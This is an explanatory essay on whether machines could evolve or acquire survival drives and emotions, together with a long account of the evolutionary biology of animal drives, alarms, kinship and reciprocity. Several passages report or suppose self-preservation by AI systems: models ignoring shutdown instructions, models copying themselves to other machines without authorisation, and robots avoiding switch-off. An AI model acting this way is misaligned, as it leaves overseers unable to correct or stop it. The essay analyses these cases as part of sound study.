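# Evolutionary arguments about survival drives and emotions in machines

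## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Animals flee from predators, guard their young and struggle when pinned down. Biologists explain this by natural selection, since ancestors that behaved this way left more offspring, which inherited the behaviour. Evolutionary arguments about machines concern whether artificial systems could acquire similar dispositions, such as a tendency to keep themselves running, a state that functions like fear, or loyalty and rivalry towards other agents. These arguments draw on evolutionary biology, computer science and philosophy, and recently also on tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

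*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, makes the well-known argument that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection and so never needed one. LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun attributes recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, meaning faults in the closed environments where developers run the agents.

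LeCun's opponents object to his argument in two ways. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, denies the premise. He argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition already selects among AI systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell does not dispute the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. In an exchange recorded by The Next Web (2019), he replied to LeCun that a robot built only to fetch coffee would have reason to stop a person from switching it off and would need no instinct to do so.

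Hendrycks addresses whether machines can evolve drives, while Russell addresses whether they need to evolve at all to behave as if they had them. Discussions often add a question about speed, which matters only if some population of machines evolves in the relevant sense. Software copies itself in seconds, so such a population could perhaps acquire in years what took animals hundreds of millions of years. Even if machines cannot evolve drives, Russell's point stands unless natural selection is the only process that can produce self-protection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) writes in *The Selfish Machine* that he had always assumed something similar, that natural selection was the only way, or at least the most plausible way, to produce selfishness. Zador and LeCun's inference needs an assumption of this kind, which is open to doubt.

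### Early history

The comparison between evolving organisms and evolving machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In July 1860, less than a year after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the American botanist Asa Gray compared species to types of boat. Owners alter a rig or a rudder and keep what works, and if boats could breed, their offspring would inherit the changes. This may be the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea in the nineteenth century.

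Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, took it much further in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for organisms, and he concluded that people were creating their own successors. Yet these successors would have no ambition, jealousy or greed, and their minds would be perpetually calm. Since they would depend on people for food, repair and reproduction, they would probably treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. (The letter then calls for the destruction of every machine, and commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or to criticise him.) Butler thus already combined fast evolution with an absence of drives,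 which is coherent because in his picture people select machines for their usefulness.

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a different kind of selection in "Ye Machine", a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867. His imaginary machine learned by association, through bands that tightened whenever the two wheels they joined turned together. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts that Marshall then supposed the machine built slightly varying copies of itself. Copies that were better at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest, and instinct would accumulate by inheritance. He thought natural selection might also give such machines sympathy and moral character. The paper was not published until 1994. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, a scientist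 in the robot factory tries to give the robots feelings such as pain and irritability directly, without evolution, and they come to despise their masters and revolt.

### What natural selection requires

Marshall's thought experiment contains all three principles to which the geneticist Richard Lewontin later reduced Darwin's scheme in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations. These principles are usually called variation, differential reproduction and heredity. *Fitness* here means the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves, and does not imply strength or health.

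The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith corrected Lewontin's third principle by showing that parents must pass on the trait but need not pass on the fitness. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. As Godfrey-Smith points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), biologists and philosophers still generally accept the recipe as a summary; the main challenge concerns genetic drift, the change in a population's make-up due to chance alone.

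None of this refers to genes, cells or carbon. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he described experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a solution containing a copying enzyme. When a substance that hinders copying was present, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, if both types start in equal numbers, the mutant is more than a thousand times as common after about 40 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so the mutation brought no advantage.

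A made-up case shows the same thing in software. A server holds 1,000 copies of a small program. Each copy contains the name of the folder where it is stored, and every day it writes one new copy of itself there. Every night a clean-up script deletes a random half of the files in the temporary folder. That folder holds 999 of the programs, so their number doubles by day, halves by night and stays at about 999. Because of a copying error, the remaining program names, and is stored in, a folder that the script never cleans. After *t* days it has 2ᵗ descendants, and their share of the population is 2ᵗ / (2ᵗ + 999), which is about half after ten days and 99.9 per cent after twenty. There is variation (the folder name), heredity (copies carry the same name) and differential reproduction (two survivors a day against one on average). Almost all the programs now escape deletion, although no line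 in any of them represents deletion or escape.

The conditions are easy to meet. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and he counts selection by human breeders as a case of the same process, so a programmer's deliberate improvement would do as well as a copying error. But conditions this general do not determine *which* traits will spread. That depends on what decides who gets copied. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, therefore separates two cases. In the *breeder scenario*, humans impose the criteria and control reproduction; in the *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and no one sets the criteria. Boudry makes nearly the same distinction with the words "domesticated" and "feral". Most dogs, for example, are the product of variation, heredity and very unequal reproduction, yet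 they are friendly because breeders did not let the aggressive ones breed.

The distinction is harder to draw for a working AI system than for a dog. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome it but object that regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Drives, emotions and goals

A *drive* is a lasting internal disposition to seek or avoid something, active across many situations. Hunger is the standard example, since it can send an animal up a tree, across a river or into a neighbour's territory, depending on where the food is. The program in the protected folder has no drive in this sense, because it does one fixed thing and would do the same if the script cleaned that folder instead. Some of the AI literature uses the term more loosely. Estep (2026) explains in *Instrumental succession* that the computer scientist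 Stephen Omohundro used "basic AI drives" to mean tendencies in behaviour, without implying any psychological mechanism. Readers who miss the difference can easily mistake a claim about what a system will tend to do for a claim about what goes on inside it.

An *emotion* is a temporary state that shifts attention, learning and action together in response to a type of situation. A deer that hears a branch crack stops feeding, turns its ears towards the sound, gets ready to run, and may avoid the spot the next day. This functional definition leaves open whether the deer, or a machine with similar states, feels anything.

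*Social motives* are dispositions directed at other agents, such as care, loyalty, reciprocity and dominance. They need a separate name because popular accounts often present a drive to dominate as a consequence of a drive to survive, though an animal can defend its life fiercely without wanting to dominate others.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because doing so serves another goal. For example, a traveller who wants a train ticket only so she can visit her sister no longer wants it if her sister turns up at the door. Staying alive can be either kind of goal. Most animals protect themselves without needing a further reason, whereas Russell's coffee robot does so only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

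*Self-preserving behaviour* is any action that makes a system's continued operation more likely, whatever its cause. The term describes only what an observer can see. Inferring a motive requires further evidence about whether the behaviour recurs in unfamiliar situations, takes new forms when the old ones fail, and stops once it no longer serves the task. Press coverage can blur the distinction between behaviour and motive. In Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio speaks of "signs of self-preservation" in experiments, and the research group Palisade speaks of "survival drives" in models that ignored instructions to shut down. The same article cautions that such behaviour probably comes from patterns in the training data and from the models' poor grasp of instructions. Bengio's phrase fits either explanation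 because it describes only what was observed, whereas "survival drives" implies a cause.

### How training changes a system

Most current AI systems get their abilities from training, which differs from evolution in ways that matter to the dispute. The basic method is *gradient descent*. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a formula measures how far its output is from the desired one. A language model is trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its error is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. That error is about 2.3 if the probability was 10 per cent and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of the error for each parameter, meaning how steeply the error rises as that parameter increases. It then applies the same rule to every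 parameter: new value = old value − step size × slope. A parameter at 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 moves to 0.48. The program then repeats the process with the next piece of text. It changes a single set of parameters, which neither competes with other sets nor reproduces, so gradient descent on its own does not meet Lewontin's conditions. Selection can occur when developers compare several trained versions and build the next one from the best.

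*Reinforcement learning* trains a system without giving it correct answers. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Imagine a cleaning robot that earns one point for each of ten rooms. The third room has a floor-level switch that turns the robot off if it bumps into it. Runs that hit the switch earn at most three points, while runs that avoid it can earn ten, so training makes the robot more likely to steer around the switch. The robot needs no notion of what being off means to learn this. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models after the first stage of training on text. According to Estep, a key part of this later stage for Claude uses feedback from an AI model, guided by a written set of principles. The fact that training increases reward does not settle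 whether the finished system pursues reward, or anything else, as a final goal.

### Three routes to self-preserving behaviour

Self-preserving behaviour could enter a machine by *selection among copies*, as in the server example. This requires a population and repeated copying with inherited differences, but the things copied don't need to be intelligent.

Self-preserving behaviour could also come from *reasoning from a goal*. This requires only one system, with a goal that reaches into the future and some grasp of how a shutdown would affect that goal. The cleaning robot behaves similarly without this reasoning, because training has already rewarded whatever kept it running. Estep doubts that the argument fits today's language models, since they have no fixed final goal and serve the temporary goals of millions of users. This is a fair objection to predictions of a permanent will to survive,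 but it applies less to a model in the middle of a long task, which has a reason to avoid interruption until the task ends.

The last route is *imitation of human text*. Language models learn from the writings of people, who fear death and often write about it. Stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). But these stories can end up in training text, where a model can learn to act like the AI they describe. Estep considers mimicry the best explanation of the self-preserving behaviour that researchers have reported in language models so far. If he is right, evolution has still played an indirect role, because natural selection shaped the people whose writing the models imitate.

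These causes produce different patterns of behaviour. Imitated self-preservation should vary with the wording of the situation and the character the model is playing. Self-preservation that serves a goal should disappear when shutting down would serve that goal better. A disposition that selection has built into a lineage can persist long after it stops being useful to anyone. Boudry notes that cattle still kick and bellow in distress after thousands of years of breeding for docility. One cause can also follow another. Current models have copied themselves to other machines without authorisation, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller and colleagues, 2026) concedes that this ability did not come from evolution. Müller and colleagues worry that a system that can copy itself, however it learned to, can become the first member of a population on which selection acts.

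## Why animals have survival drives, emotions and social motives

The program in the protected folder outlasts its rivals without any drive because the clean-up script does the same thing every night. An animal's food and enemies turn up in different places from day to day, so an animal that always did the same thing would soon die. It needs some way to tell which action suits the moment. Hunger, pain and fear guide that choice, although none of them is about leaving offspring, which determines whether a disposition spreads.

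### Why animals do not pursue fitness itself

Natural selection gives animals desires for things that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than a desire to reproduce as much as possible. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides explain why. Fitness is a distant consequence of what an animal does, so the animal cannot observe it when it acts. A mouse choosing between two seeds cannot find out which will bring it more grandchildren, but it can taste which is sweeter. If sweet seeds gave its ancestors more energy, the mice that sought sweetness left more young, and the taste for sweetness spread. Biologists call this taste a *proximate* cause of the mouse's choice, meaning the mechanism at work in the animal, and the history of selection behind it the *ultimate* cause.

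The cues can be oddly specific. Rats will eat an unfamiliar food if they have smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not elsewhere on its body. A newly hatched greylag goose treats the first large moving thing that stays close for long enough as its parent. Both rules worked because what a live rat had just eaten was usually safe and the large thing beside the nest was usually a goose.

A rule of this kind keeps operating even when the cue no longer predicts the benefit. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who eat too many calories would start to enjoy lettuce and stop enjoying cheeseburgers. The page quotes Tooby and Cosmides's description of organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers".

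Some evolutionists thought human beings might be an exception. The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Paul Turke proposed that conscious planning is general enough to keep people's behaviour close to what maximises fitness, even in modern conditions. Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning evolved and that it let people live in new habitats. But they argue that a planner still needs goals and a way to recognise when it has reached them, and that both come from cues that were associated with fitness in the past. Everyday behaviour supports their argument, since hardly any man donates to every sperm bank that would take him, as a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would.

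Some of these proximate goals can be defined precisely in terms of *homeostasis*, the regulation that keeps internal quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar within the range in which cells can work. A person whose temperature falls below about 37 °C shivers and looks for a coat, and one who overheats sweats and looks for shade. Shivering and sweating correct the temperature from inside the body, while the drive to find a coat or shade corrects it through behaviour. Hunger works the same way, growing with the deficit and fading after a meal, so bread that is delicious before lunch is unappealing after it. An animal can therefore protect its life without any idea of death, since it need only keep a few quantities in range. Engineers have also built this principle into machines.

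Homeostasis doesn't explain every drive. Sexual desire doesn't correct a shortage that threatens the body. Pain can begin before an injury disturbs any quantity the body regulates. Knowledge is a poor substitute for pain, since people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly even when they know that burns and fractures are harmful. Fear has to begin before the injury itself, because an antelope that reacted to a lion only after its blood pressure fell would react too late.

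### Emotions as ways of coordinating the whole animal

An animal's many separate abilities can interfere with each other. Tooby and Cosmides's later summary, *Emotions*, from the UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology, uses the example of sleep and flight. Falling asleep requires a slow heart and dulled attention, while escaping from a lion requires the opposite, and an animal that did half of each would be eaten. They therefore propose that an emotion is a higher-level program that switches other programs on, off or into a different mode.

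Suppose someone walking home at night hears a rustle in the bushes. In Tooby and Cosmides's account, mechanisms that monitor for danger use the darkness and the noise to estimate that a predator or an enemy is near. Other mechanisms rank this situation above hunger or tiredness. A signal then goes out to the rest of the mind and body, and each part responds in its own way. Hearing may sharpen, and shadows that looked like nothing before now look like a man with a knife. The walker stops thinking about dinner and starts thinking of places as safe or unsafe. On this theory, fear is all these changes together, not the racing heart or the feeling alone.

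Such a program could evolve only for situations that recurred over many generations, had recognisable signs, and made an uncoordinated response harmful. The animal doesn't need to know what the program is for. Anger makes people want to hurt whoever wronged them, and Tooby and Cosmides think it evolved because angry retaliation deters future wrongs. They stress that the angry person doesn't have to represent deterrence, even unconsciously. The person just wants revenge, even when it will deter no one.

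In *Evolutionary Explanations of Emotions* (1990), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse described emotions as specialised states that adjust body, thought and behaviour to the threats and opportunities of particular situations. He and others have extended this account to low mood, which may help people give up on goals they can't reach.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best-known critic of the idea that each named emotion is a separate inherited program. She points out that heart rate, facial movements and brain activity vary widely between episodes of fear, and overlap with those of anger or disgust. Tooby and Cosmides could answer that a good fear program would make an animal freeze in one case and run in another. But that answer makes their theory harder to test, and it is already hard to test because it relies on ancestral situations that nobody can observe. The claim that animals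 need to coordinate their abilities, and do, is better supported than any particular list of emotions.

### Why most alarms are false

Fear often seems excessive. Birds scatter at a falling leaf, and people have panic attacks in supermarkets. Nesse shows in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) that a well-adjusted defence should produce many such false alarms.

Suppose an animal loses *C* by fleeing, whether or not there is a predator, and that fleeing always works. If it stays, it loses nothing when there is no predator and *H* when there is one. If the chance of a predator is *p*, the average loss from staying is *p* × *H*. The animal therefore does better to flee whenever *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 100, it should flee from any noise that has more than a 1 per cent chance of coming from a predator. Nesse reaches the same threshold with a loss of 100 calories from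 fleeing and 10,000 from a lion attack.

He adds that 99 per cent of responses will then be false alarms. This holds only for noises right at the threshold, since some noises are much more likely to come from a predator. In a made-up case, an antelope hears 1,000 noises. Of these, 900 are faint, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of coming from a predator; 90 are louder, with a 2 per cent chance; and 10 are very loud, with a 60 per cent chance. The table compares four rules for this case, using the same costs of 1 and 100.

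| Rule | Flights | False alarms | Predators missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 960 |
| Flee if a predator is more likely than not | 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 370 |
| Flee if the chance is above 1 per cent | 100 | 92.2 | 1.8 | 280 |
| Always flee | 1,000 | 990.4 | 0 | 1,000 |

The 1 per cent rule does the least harm overall, although 92 per cent of its alarms are false. It makes 94 errors, compared with fewer than eight for the seemingly more sensible rule above it. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, natural selection reduces the harm that errors do rather than their number.

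The threshold depends on circumstances. If fleeing saves the animal only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 per cent, because fleeing is then half as useful. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* includes lost feeding time among the disadvantages of fleeing. That loss is greater for a starving animal, so it should tolerate more risk. Constant alarm also wastes energy and damages the body over the long run. The more easily an animal can tell the sound of a lion from the wind, the fewer false alarms it needs for the same safety.

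Nesse applies the principle to medicine. Coughing, vomiting, fever and anxiety are often stronger than a patient needs, so doctors can usually suppress them safely, though suppressing a cough after surgery occasionally leads to pneumonia. But the principle is easy to overuse, because one can make almost any level of anxiety look optimal by supposing that the danger was bad enough. Nesse's calorie figures are only illustrative. To show that a particular fear is well adjusted, someone would need separate measurements of the harm from false alarms, the harm from missed dangers, and the chance of danger.

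### Helping relatives

Animals also run risks for others. This looks like a problem for Darwin's theory, since a disposition that lowers an animal's own fitness should die out. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton solved much of the problem by counting copies of genes, not only an individual's own offspring.

Suppose a rare gene variant causes an animal to help its full sibling. The helper loses *c* = 1 offspring by helping, and the sibling gains *b* = 3. Full siblings have an even chance of sharing such a variant through their parents, so their relatedness, *r*, is 0.5. On average, the variant loses one offspring through the helper and gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 through the sibling, so it spreads. Under *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*. Between half-siblings, with *r* = 0.25, the same act would gain only 0.75 and the variant would decline. The biologist J.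 B. S. Haldane had earlier joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

Measuring these quantities in the wild takes years. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) draws on a study, begun in 1994, of a small woodland bird near Sheffield. All the birds try to breed, but most nests fail, usually because of predators. When a nest fails late in the season, some of the parents, mostly males, help feed another pair's chicks. In genetic tests, 186 helpers had an average relatedness of 0.16 to the brood they helped, about a third of that between full siblings.

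Each helper raised a male chick's chance of joining the breeding population by about 6 percentage points. Over a typical brood, this came to 0.292 extra male recruits per helper (the researchers counted males because young females mostly leave the area). Multiplying this by the relatedness of 0.16 gives 0.0467. A small gain in the helped father's survival brought the total benefit to 0.0479, while the helper's loss was 0.0287 in the same units. The benefit was about 67 per cent greater than the loss.

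The estimate of how much helping reduces a bird's survival depends on an inference. Birds that helped had a 56 per cent chance of surviving to the next season, the same as birds that had no relatives to help. But 42 per cent of the birds that had relatives to help did not help them, and only 24 per cent of those survived, which suggests that they were in poor condition. If the birds without relatives were a similar mixture of strong and weak birds, about 79 per cent of the strong ones must have survived, and helping reduced the helpers' chance of survival by 23 percentage points.

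If Hatchwell and colleagues overestimated the loss from helping, the net benefit is even greater, though helping may no longer count as a sacrifice. If they underestimated it, the loss would have to reach about 38 percentage points before it cancelled the benefit, and strong birds would then need an implausible survival rate of 94 per cent. The estimate of the benefit is less secure. Its margin of error runs from 0.11 to 0.53 recruits, and at the lowest value the benefit would be about 0.019, which is less than the estimated loss.

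*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* raises a more basic objection to studies of this kind. They take a behaviour that already exists, which selection has presumably favoured, and check whether the estimates satisfy the inequality. A real test of the rule would vary relatedness, cost and benefit and see whether the behaviour evolves as predicted, as Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) did with simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Theorists also disagree about how much the rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general mathematical form covers every case of natural selection, including those that have nothing to do with family. The tits still show that the benefits to relatives can be enough to outweigh the cost of this kind of help, since the researchers found no benefit to the helper's own survival or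 later breeding.

The birds recognise kin by calls they learned when young, not by calculating relatedness. A considerable share of helpers end up feeding unrelated chicks and gain nothing from it. Like the taste for sweetness, their helpfulness responds to a cue that usually, but not always, goes with the benefit.

### Reciprocity, gratitude and guilt

Relatedness can't explain help between strangers. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the favour. He listed several conditions, which *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* summarises. Helping must take little from the giver and be valuable to the receiver, and the two must be likely to meet again. The danger is cheating, because an individual that takes help and gives none does better in any single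 encounter.

Reciprocity can resist cheats if partners are likely enough to meet again. In each round, both partners can help. The giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*, and after each round the chance of another is *w*. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *w*). If both partners play "tit for tat", helping in the first round and then copying what the other did last, each gains *b* − *c* per round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat who never helps gains *b* from such a partner once and nothing after that. Reciprocity therefore resists cheats when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chance of meeting again must exceed one third. If it is 0.8, the partnership lasts five rounds on average and each reciprocator gains 10, compared with 3 for the cheat.

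This shows only that reciprocity can persist once it is common. A lone reciprocator among cheats helps each new partner in the first round and gets nothing back. Tit for tat also does badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental refusal sets off a long series of retaliations. A version that overlooks a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b* (two times in three with these numbers) does better when mistakes happen.

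Evidence of reciprocal helping in animals was slow to arrive, partly because an animal may return a favour only years later. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) followed superb starlings in Kenya through 40 breeding seasons. Many of these birds alternate between raising their own chicks and helping at other nests. The researchers could have seen a helper receive help in return in 528 pairs, and they saw it in 142 of them, on average 272 days later. Birds in reciprocating pairs helped each other at a rate 169 per cent higher than birds in other pairs, after adjustment for kinship.

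A bird also helped a breeder 76 per cent more when the two were related by about 0.19 than when they were unrelated. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that some pairs help each other because they get on well, regardless of how much help each has received. This matters less for the evolutionary argument than it seems, because a lasting preference for certain companions may be the proximate motive through which reciprocity works. *Reciprocity*, a review of behaviour in several species, reports a similar pattern in vampire bats, which feed hungry companions with regurgitated blood. The amounts that bats give and receive are correlated, and researchers have repeated the finding in captivity by withholding food from one bat for a day and recording who fed it on its return.

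Trivers thought that the risks of reciprocity had shaped human emotions. Gratitude makes people want to repay a favour, especially when it was a large sacrifice for the giver. Guilt makes a cheat want to make amends before the partnership breaks down, and moral anger makes cheating dangerous. Guilt and forgiveness could repair the mistakes that ruin tit for tat. Trivers offered this account as an interpretation of what was then known about human psychology, and it is harder to test than the condition *w* > *c*/*b*.

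The economist Robert Frank described a different advantage of emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Sometimes a person does better by being unable to act in their own interest. In one of his examples, a man owns a briefcase worth $200, and taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. If he is known to be rational, he is an easy target, because thieves can predict that he won't go to court. But if he is known to fly into a rage when robbed, thieves leave him alone, so he seldom loses earnings because of his temper. Frank argued that guilt works similarly. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner, even in deals where no one could catch a cheat.

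Frank's argument requires that other people can detect the emotion and that it is hard to fake, since otherwise cheats could gain the reputation without having the feeling. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported some support for this in 1993. Students who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether their partners would cooperate in a game played only once. The result is modest, and many people could still lie successfully.

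### Rivalry and dangerous fights

Natural selection has also produced motives to compete, which can work against the drive to survive. Two stags that want to live have a good reason to avoid fighting, and most contests between animals of the same species end without serious injury. John Maynard Smith and George Price began using game theory to study such contests in 1973. In a simplified model called the Hawk–Dove game, some animals fight until one is injured (Hawks), while others display but retreat from a real fight (Doves).

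Suppose winning a fight raises an animal's fitness by *V* and an injury lowers it by *D*. When two Hawks fight, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each gains (*V* − *D*)/2 on average. A Dove that meets a Hawk gains nothing. If *V* is greater than *D*, fighting is always the better strategy and the whole population becomes Hawks. If *D* is greater, Hawks spread only until they make up *V*/*D* of the population. With *V* = 2 and *D* = 10, that is one animal in five.

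Leimar and McNamara (2023) explain in *Game theory in biology* that deadly fights evolve when a contest decides most of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce. Only one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, so the queens fight to the death even though they are likely to be relatives. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig fight over the females there, and a comparison of species shows that injuries are worse where fewer females emerge. These insects have stings and jaws that are good at killing. A stag that loses, by contrast, can compete again the next year, and the horns and antlers of many larger animals have evolved towards display and pushing contests.

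### When selection sacrifices the individual

A queen that risks death for a colony is at least trying to become a mother. Most worker honeybees never reproduce at all, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies because its barbed sting tears out of its body. Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that sterile insects had at first seemed to him fatal to his whole theory. Hamilton's rule removes much of the difficulty. If a queen mates with one male for life, her daughters are on average as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own young. A daughter then loses nothing, genetically, by raising siblings, and any small advantage of working together makes it the better option. Hatchwell and colleagues note that the most complex insect societies evolved by way of such monogamy. (Honeybee queens now mate with many males, but their workers have long since specialised in work.)

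Self-sacrifice is more extreme in cells than in bees. As an embryo's hand develops, cells between the fingers kill themselves in an orderly way, which separates the fingers. Biologists have traced every cell in the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and found that 131 of the 1,090 body cells formed during development die this way. The cells of a body come from one fertilised egg and carry practically the same genes, so *r* is close to 1. A skin cell has no descendants outside the body, so its genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm. A cell that dies at the right time helps the body pass on those genes.

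In cancer, selection acts on the cells separately. A mutation that blocks a cell's self-destruction lets the cell leave more daughter cells, which inherit the mutation and can acquire others. This is natural selection for survival and multiplication within the body, and it meets all the conditions that Lewontin listed. It usually ends when the patient dies, because the tumour cannot spread to another body.

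Some animals die as a direct result of breeding. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim up the rivers where they hatched, spawn once and die within weeks. In 1973, Eric Charnov and William Schaffer worked out when natural selection favours such a life. If young animals mature in a year, each egg has a chance *Y* of producing a breeding adult, and an adult that holds back some effort has a chance *P* of living to breed again, then holding back adds as many breeding adults to the next year, on average, as laying *P*/*Y* extra eggs. If *P* is 10 per cent and *Y* is 0.2 per cent, selection favours breeding once and dying if it produces more than 50 extra eggs. The less likely adults are to survive, the fewer extra eggs are needed.

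Natural selection favours whatever gets copied, and it favours an individual's survival only as far as copying depends on it. The antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, illustrates this. In many species, every male dies within a few weeks of the mating season because the stress hormones that help him keep up the effort of mating also make his immune system fail. The females live on because their young need months of milk.

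## How fast evolution runs in organisms and in software

A new generation of antechinus takes a year to mature, while a small program can copy itself in a second. The pace of evolution depends on generation length, but also on population size, how much better the favoured variants reproduce, where new variants come from, what offspring inherit, and how much time and other resources it takes to find out which variants are better. Software has a large advantage in some of these respects and none in others.

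### How long a variant takes to spread

Suppose one individual in a population of *N* carries a new variant, and carriers leave 1 per cent more copies than the rest. Biologists write this advantage as *s*, so here *s* = 0.01. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + *s*. This ratio starts at about 1/*N* and reaches about *N* when only one non-carrier is left, so it has to grow by a factor of about *N*². If *s* is small, this takes about ln(*N*²)/*s*, or 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, generations.

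For a population of one million, ln(*N*) is about 13.8, and the variant needs about 2,760 generations. Under much stronger selection, where the variant's odds double every generation, it goes from one in a million to half the population in 20 generations and to nearly all of it in 20 more. The table converts both cases into time.

| Population | One generation | Time if *s* = 0.01 | Time if the odds double |
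|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 years | 69,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Bacteria in a laboratory flask | 3.6 hours | 416 days | 6 days |
| A small self-copying program | 1 second | 46 minutes | 40 seconds |
| AI models, with a release every three months | 3 months | 690 years | 10 years |

Whether AI evolves quickly depends on what counts as a generation. If each release of a commercial model is one generation, AI evolves more slowly than bacteria.

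The calculation keeps the advantage and the population size constant, and it starts only once the variant exists. It also leaves out chance, though a single carrier may leave no copies of the variant even if it is slightly better than average. A new variant with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving while it is still rare, so the same improvement has to arise about 50 times, on average, before it becomes established. The calculation also follows one variant at a time, whereas a large population may contain several that compete with each other. An elaborate trait such as fear needs many variants, some of which help only once others are in place.

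A population a thousand times as large takes only 50 per cent longer, because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*. But a large population also produces more new variants per generation, and luck affects it less. With only 100 competing AI models, the formula would be unreliable. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage would take over in about 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for a variant with no advantage.

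### The longest evolution experiment

The best measurements of evolution over many generations come from bacteria. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski filled 12 flasks with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one cell. Apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium every day since, according to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before their sugar runs out. That takes log₂(100), or 6.64, doublings a day, which averages one every 3.6 hours, the figure in the table.

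The bacteria had completed 75,000 generations when the experiment moved to Texas in 2022 (UT Austin, 2022). The experiment returned to Michigan State University after another 7,000, for a total of about 82,000 (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*). Humans would need roughly two million years to go through that many generations.

The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, and the bacteria revive when thawed, so an evolved population can compete directly with its own ancestor. The researchers mix the two in equal numbers, let them grow for a day and count each kind. Fitness rises quickly at first. *Reducing the ionizing radiation background does not significantly affect the evolution* estimates a gain of about 13 per cent in the first 500 generations, or 75 days. Later gains are smaller, but every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*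 notes that a biologist of the 1990s might have expected the bacteria to reach an optimum within a few thousand generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with one that keeps rising ever more slowly, and the second fitted better.

The bacteria improved at competing for sugar under the conditions of the experiment, the ability that determined which of them left descendants. These gains don't amount to faster growth in general. *The stagnation paradox* points out that when evolved bacteria grow in a flask of their own, they produce fewer cells than their ancestor does, though larger ones.

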